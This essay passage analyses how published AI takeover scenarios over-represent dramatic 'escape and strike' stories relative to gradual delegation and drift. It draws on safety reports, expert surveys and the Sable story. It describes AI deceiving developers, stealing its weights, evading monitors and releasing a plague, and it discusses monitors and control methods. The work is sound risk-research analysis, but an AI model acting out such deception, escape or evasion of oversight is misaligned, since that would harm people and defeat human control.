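|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape and strike | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 67% |
| Gradual delegation | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 22% |
| Many systems drifting together | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 11% |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.27 | 100% |

Delegation is the most likely mechanism here, but a reader relying on the public record would think escape was three times as likely as delegation. Persuasive selection is one possible reason for the gap, because advocates who choose escape stories for their persuasive effect raise q for escape. Anything else that makes a story easier to write or publish also raises q.

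Nobody can calculate p from the record alone. If the three mechanisms were equally likely and had publication chances of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the shares would again be 67%, 22% and 11%. They would also be the same if writers publicized every mechanism equally readily and the mechanisms really did account for 67%, 22% and 11% of the danger, in which case the record would be balanced by likelihood. Because the shares must add up to 100%, only two of them are independent, but there are four unknowns, two for the probabilities and two for the relative chances of publication. An investigator therefore needs outside information, such as a survey of what experts think likely or a count of the stories that people drafted and never published.

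The invented numbers also give an idea of how much work a correction would take. Imagine a record of 100 pieces, with 67 on escape, 22 on delegation and 11 on drift. For escape to fall to its proper 30% without anyone withdrawing a piece, the total would have to grow to

67 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 223 pieces

Writers would need to add about 67 pieces on delegation and 56 on drift, and none on escape.

### What anyone has measured

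According to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, researchers have given the "largest share of attention" to loss-of-control scenarios that are active and unintentional. This claim appears in a diagram caption without a count of papers to support it, so it is an informed judgement rather than a measurement. It also concerns what researchers study, which may differ from what the public hears.

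The section on loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* doesn't repeat the claim, but it is an example of the pattern because it sets passive loss of control aside. The report covers some related worries under human autonomy, including the possibility that many small losses of independence could add up until they affect whole institutions. It calls this highly speculative, partly because researchers have no good way to detect such a build-up.

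Chin and colleagues agreed in July 2026 that discussion of AI loss of control typically concerns takeover by capable, misaligned systems. They want to broaden that discussion because they define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, AI far below superintelligence can cause people to lose some control, even if the AI gains none. Their reading of the literature supports the 2025 claim, though they too describe a tendency without counting how often it appears. The imbalance may be smaller in public conversation, since technology outpacing human oversight came up nearly as often as misaligned superintelligence in the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed.

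More attention hasn't produced much detail either, and even the favoured mechanism has more stories than careful threat models. The 2025 edition said that researchers had described the routes from loss of control to catastrophe only "in broad strokes", and the 2026 edition still lists a lack of detailed threat modelling among the main gaps in the evidence.

### An old survey of what experts expected

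Comparing attention with likelihood requires asking experts which mechanism they expect. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett did this in August 2020 for *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), writing to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, of whom 75 replied. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and to divide 100% probability among five scenarios and an "other" option.

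Clarke and colleagues chose the five scenarios that had been most prominent in earlier discussions. One is named after Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and two come from an essay called "What failure looks like". In all three, misaligned AI takes control of the future. In the other two, war or deliberate misuse causes the catastrophe, so people may still be in charge until it happens.

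The median answers in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* were between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". The average for "other" was 25%, compared with about 17% if respondents had split their answers evenly among the six options. Most of the other scenarios that respondents described had no public write-up. If coverage should match likelihood, this is a clear sign of imbalance, since researchers gave the highest probability to a category that outsiders mostly couldn't read about. But "other" combines many possibilities, and each one might be less likely than any of the five.

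The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control. Clarke and colleagues wrote that most of the community's discussion focused on scenarios of this kind. The size of the bias depends on what "most" means. If it meant 80% of the discussion, these scenarios were about four times as likely as the others to get publicity, since the median respondent gave the two groups even odds. If it meant 60%, they were only 1.5 times as likely. Choosing between these estimates would require a count of how much discussion each group received.

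The survey also suggests that readers narrow the record further. Bostrom's book describes many scenarios, but Clarke and colleagues named only one after it, the one they thought most people remembered. They later considered the name a mistake. By 2020, 69% of respondents thought that scenario was less likely than they had when they entered the field. Some may have changed their estimate because other catastrophes now seemed likely to happen first, not because a sudden takeover seemed less plausible in itself.

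These results predate everyday chatbot use. Clarke and colleagues advise caution because the scenarios may have overlapped. A reader also pointed out that the definition covered disasters that a well-designed AI could have prevented, such as a nuclear war in a world without advanced AI.

The respondents disagreed so much that a record that seemed balanced to one of them would have seemed badly skewed to another. At least one person gave each of the five scenarios a probability of 70% or more, while 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. Their typical confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

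In a more recent survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts named the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk. One said that people wrongly rule out catastrophe. Another thought that people worry about an evil AI when the most pressing current danger is corporations using AI unethically. The two would correct public beliefs in different directions.

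### Why else might the record be lopsided?

Writers may concentrate on escape and strike for the innocent reason that it could kill everyone quickly, which would fit the standard of expected harm. But severity can't be the whole reason. In MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, people willingly hand control to an AI that is just as hostile to human survival as Sable. The two stories are equally severe, but Sable's escape is much better known.

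Some mechanisms are also easier to tell as stories. Dated scenarios such as AI 2027 need something to happen in each period, and an escape or an attack supplies an event. A ministry's gradual loss of the ability to overrule its software is harder to include because it doesn't happen on a particular date.

Some mechanisms are also easier to study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes passively ceding control in its definition of loss of control. But to make risk assessment more concrete, it recommends tracking warning signs such as autonomous replication, resistance to shutdown and self-improvement. Laboratories can test for these because they are things an AI does. The bias towards striking experiments that Uuk and colleagues acknowledged also favours mechanisms that can be tested this way.

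Mechanisms that get attention also attract more of it. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* describes passive loss of control, then devotes the rest of its section to active loss of control because people discuss it more. This is a sensible way to summarise a field, but it gives governments an official review whose emphasis comes partly from earlier discussion. Advocates then cite the review as evidence of what experts worry about.

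Another explanation is that the best-informed people don't write. In the jasmi.news interview, Kokotajlo said that dozens of people could have written his 2021 forecast as accurately as he did, but they were busy building AI at companies such as OpenAI or trying to make it safe. He also suspected that people avoid writing scenarios so that nobody can criticise their predictions. His interviewer, Jasmine Sun, depends as a journalist on whoever is willing to publish a blog post or pick up the phone, and she thought this "really skews" what journalists and policymakers believe.

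The silence of busy staff skews the record only if they expect something different from the people who do write. If they would have written about every mechanism in the same proportions as everyone else, their silence lowers every q in the model by the same factor, so the record is smaller but the shares don't change. Kokotajlo says that many of them expect roughly what AI 2027 describes, which suggests that their stories would mostly add to the many already published about intelligence explosions. But he has an obvious interest in believing that insiders agree with him, and there is no published count of how many do.

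The lack of detailed accounts from optimists may matter more. Kokotajlo particularly wanted people who expect AI to go well to describe in detail who would control the systems and how anyone would make them safe. He said his own team's Slowdown ending was "ironically" the most comprehensive positive vision available. If he is right, the most detailed account of a good outcome comes from people who mainly expect a bad one.

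### What a lopsided record costs

When most people know a single story, critics who find a flaw in it may think they have shown that the danger isn't real. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the legal and security site Lawfare, gives many reasons to doubt the Sable story. The AI's makers could have paid attention when it began thinking in a language they couldn't interpret. Better company security might have stopped it from stealing its weights, and better laboratory security might have prevented the plague. Cheap AI monitors could have read its outputs and emails. Kraus finds it especially implausible that a model able to solve the Riemann hypothesis would go on sale without real safety testing, and that nobody would suspect AI during a plague lasting years.

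These are good objections to the plot, and several are also good policies. Kraus doesn't treat them as refuting the risk. He concludes that nobody yet knows how hard alignment will be or whether a misaligned system would win, and that it is "far too early for skeptics to declare victory".

A less careful reader who took the record as her guide could badly misjudge the danger. Suppose, using the invented numbers from the table, that someone proved escape and strike to be impossible. This reader would think that 67% of the danger had gone, when only 30% had. She would underestimate the remaining danger, which would come from the mechanisms she had heard least about.

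The familiar takeover story can also shape preparation. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a framework for responding to such emergencies, uses the 2026 safety report's definition, in which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Its stated reason is that this limits the work to catastrophic cases, which need a different and more urgent response. That is reasonable for an emergency plan, but such a plan takes effect only when somebody notices an incident. Gradual delegation may never produce one, so a government that had prepared only for incidents might never use its plan.

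Even within active loss of control, researchers had done little to study or guard against people deliberately instructing an AI to resist human control, according to the 2025 safety report. This neglect might be justified if few people would want to do so, but there was little evidence about how many would.

### The defence that an illustration need not be typical

Authors can reply that they never presented their story as representative. The organiser of a fire drill may rehearse a fire that blocks the main staircase, even if it isn't the most probable one, because people will learn more from it. Yudkowsky and Soares can likewise tell an unusual story to show that a superintelligence would have some way to win, and one good example is enough for that.

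I think this defence works for a single book but not for the whole record. Readers don't keep track of which stories were illustrations and which were forecasts. They remember what they have met most often, so if every author independently picks the most vivid illustration, the result looks like agreement about what will happen. No individual author is at fault, so criticising authors is unlikely to help. The more promising remedies give writers a reason to write about different scenarios, or help readers judge how much weight to put on what they have read.

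### Grids of variables

In *The future of AI*, the Centre for Future Generations deliberately tried to cover a range of possibilities. It presents five scenarios, which differ mainly in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or many control AI. Each scenario has two endings and a list of assumptions, so readers can discount a scenario if they reject one of its assumptions. Plateau, for example, assumes that a shortage of good data limits what larger models can learn, while Take-off assumes that AI systems take over their own development.

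The grid produces a much wider range of futures than AI 2027 does, but it adds few takeover mechanisms, because neither variable describes how an AI would gain power. Take-off has two endings. In the one called Loss of control, AI systems pretend to serve humanity while pursuing goals their developers never intended, which is the familiar deceptive AI scenario. The other combines "machine-led governance" with an end to scarcity. Someone who fears passive loss of control might count that as a takeover too, if people could no longer take the decisions back.

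CFG chose its scenarios to be diverse and thought-provoking as well as plausible, so the number of endings doesn't imply that loss of control has a one-in-ten chance. A government can still use the scenarios to check whether a policy would work in several different futures.

Adding more variables soon makes the grid unmanageable. In the comments on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, a researcher described a project that broke scenarios into dimensions, such as the speed of progress or the type of AI, with three or four possible settings for each. A dozen dimensions with four settings each would give

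4¹² = 16,777,216 combinations

and the researcher's own list ran to tens of millions. The plan was to ask people how likely each setting was and discard the improbable combinations. This is sensible, but it means that opinions about likelihood decide what survives, so the grid can't replace them.

### Checklists from safety engineering

Engineers can also look for dangers that nobody has turned into a story. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts a technique that safety-critical industries have used for decades. The analyst first lists the outcomes to prevent. She then maps the system as controllers, the processes they control, and the signals between them, and asks how each link could fail. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses four fixed questions for the last step.

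The questions are easier to follow with an example. Imagine an official who supervises an AI that decides claims for welfare benefits.

- She might have accurate information and still approve a harmful decision, perhaps because she has stopped reading the files.
- She might act on late or false reports, whether because the AI deceives her or because a database is faulty.
- She might order the system to stop, and the order might never take effect.
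- The order might take effect, and the office might be unable to pay anyone without the software.

Only one of these cases mentions a deceptive AI, and even there an ordinary fault would have the same effect. The first and last cases are passive loss of control and dependence, which storytellers tend to neglect. The method reveals them because the analyst has to ask about every link in the system, including the dull ones.

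Barrett and colleagues studied a simple system with a single controller. They say they haven't fully addressed systems with several AI agents, AI that improves itself, systems with no single controller, or controllers that combine people and AI. Those are the conditions for joint seizure, an intelligence explosion and much gradual delegation, so their analysis still doesn't cover most of the takeover mechanisms. They also leave open whether the technique could work for superintelligence.

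Choosing which outcomes to prevent can reintroduce bias at the start. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* uses outcomes that AI developers and their executives would find unacceptable, including lost revenue, reputational damage and loss of control over the company's own infrastructure. A labour union or a finance ministry would list different outcomes and find different failures. A checklist can also show that a failure is possible without showing how likely it is.

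### Branches, contests and labels

Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that the two endings of AI 2027 were meant to counter the illusion of certainty that a single path creates. They show that the outcome is open, but they don't offer a second takeover mechanism, because people keep control in the Slowdown ending. Both endings also share everything that happens before the committee's vote, including the automation of AI research, so a reader who doubts that part will doubt both.

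He also invited others to write continuations from whatever point they disagreed with. These would help more, especially one that left the story early and described AI spreading through offices and ministries without an intelligence explosion. But few people took up the group's invitations. Its scenario contest received about 15 entries, mostly of very low quality by Kokotajlo's account.

Kokotajlo gave two examples of weak entries that he marked down for plausibility. In one, life goes on as normal until a superintelligence suddenly hacks its way out of a data centre and takes over. In the other, the Pope gives a speech and the world moves to global government. A sudden breakout is close to the popular picture of AI takeover, so an open contest can easily attract more of what the record already contains. The judging also depended on what the group found plausible, though he admired some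 work by other people, including a scenario by Rudolf Laine.

The small response isn't surprising, given the labour involved. AI 2027 took five people more than half a year, or at least two and a half years of one person's work. Kokotajlo asked optimists for at least a tenth of its detail. If effort is proportional to detail, a response would take about three months of full-time work, which is a lot to ask of a volunteer with a job at an AI company.

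Short exercises get more people to write scenarios. Kokotajlo described sessions in which participants had three hours to write one, then taped the results to a wall in order of how fast events moved. But the sessions took place under the Chatham House rule, which protects participants' identities, and he said he couldn't post the scenarios online, so outsiders can't read this more varied set of stories. Organisers could ask participants at the start whether they would allow anonymous publication.

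Labels take much less work, and a careful reader who sees a scenario marked "forecast" or "recommendation" knows how to judge it. Kokotajlo said that some people still took AI 2027 as a statement of what will happen, although he thought most didn't. Labels also tend to disappear when a journalist or video maker retells the story. The AI in Context team published a list of changes for its Sable video, which addresses this problem well, but only for viewers who look it up.

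Readers can't learn from either kind of label how likely the story is compared with the alternatives. An author could add one sentence, such as "we think about a third of takeovers would look broadly like this". That would give readers a direct estimate of p, which they can't work out from the record however much they read. The estimate might be wrong, but others could dispute it.

### Paying for the missing stories

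Instead of waiting for volunteers, an organisation that funds this work could draw up a list of mechanisms, assign them to paid writers by lot, and publish every competent result at the same length and with the same prominence. Each mechanism's share of the collection would then depend on the list, not on what each writer found exciting. If the funder wanted coverage to match likelihood, it could commission stories in proportion to how likely surveyed experts think each mechanism is. A funder who cared more about neglect would commission stories only about the mechanisms with the least coverage.

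Either plan needs better figures than anyone now has. Researchers would have to sample books, articles, talks and videos from a given year and have several people classify the mechanism in each, as Koçak and colleagues did for arguments in podcasts. They would also have to repeat the 2020 survey with clearer categories that separate passive loss of control from misuse and war. The three-round method that Saeri and colleagues used would suit this survey, because experts who disagreed only about what a category meant could discover this and correct their answers.

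The repeated survey should also ask anyone who chooses "other" to describe the scenarios they had in mind in a paragraph, in addition to giving a number, which would take little extra effort.
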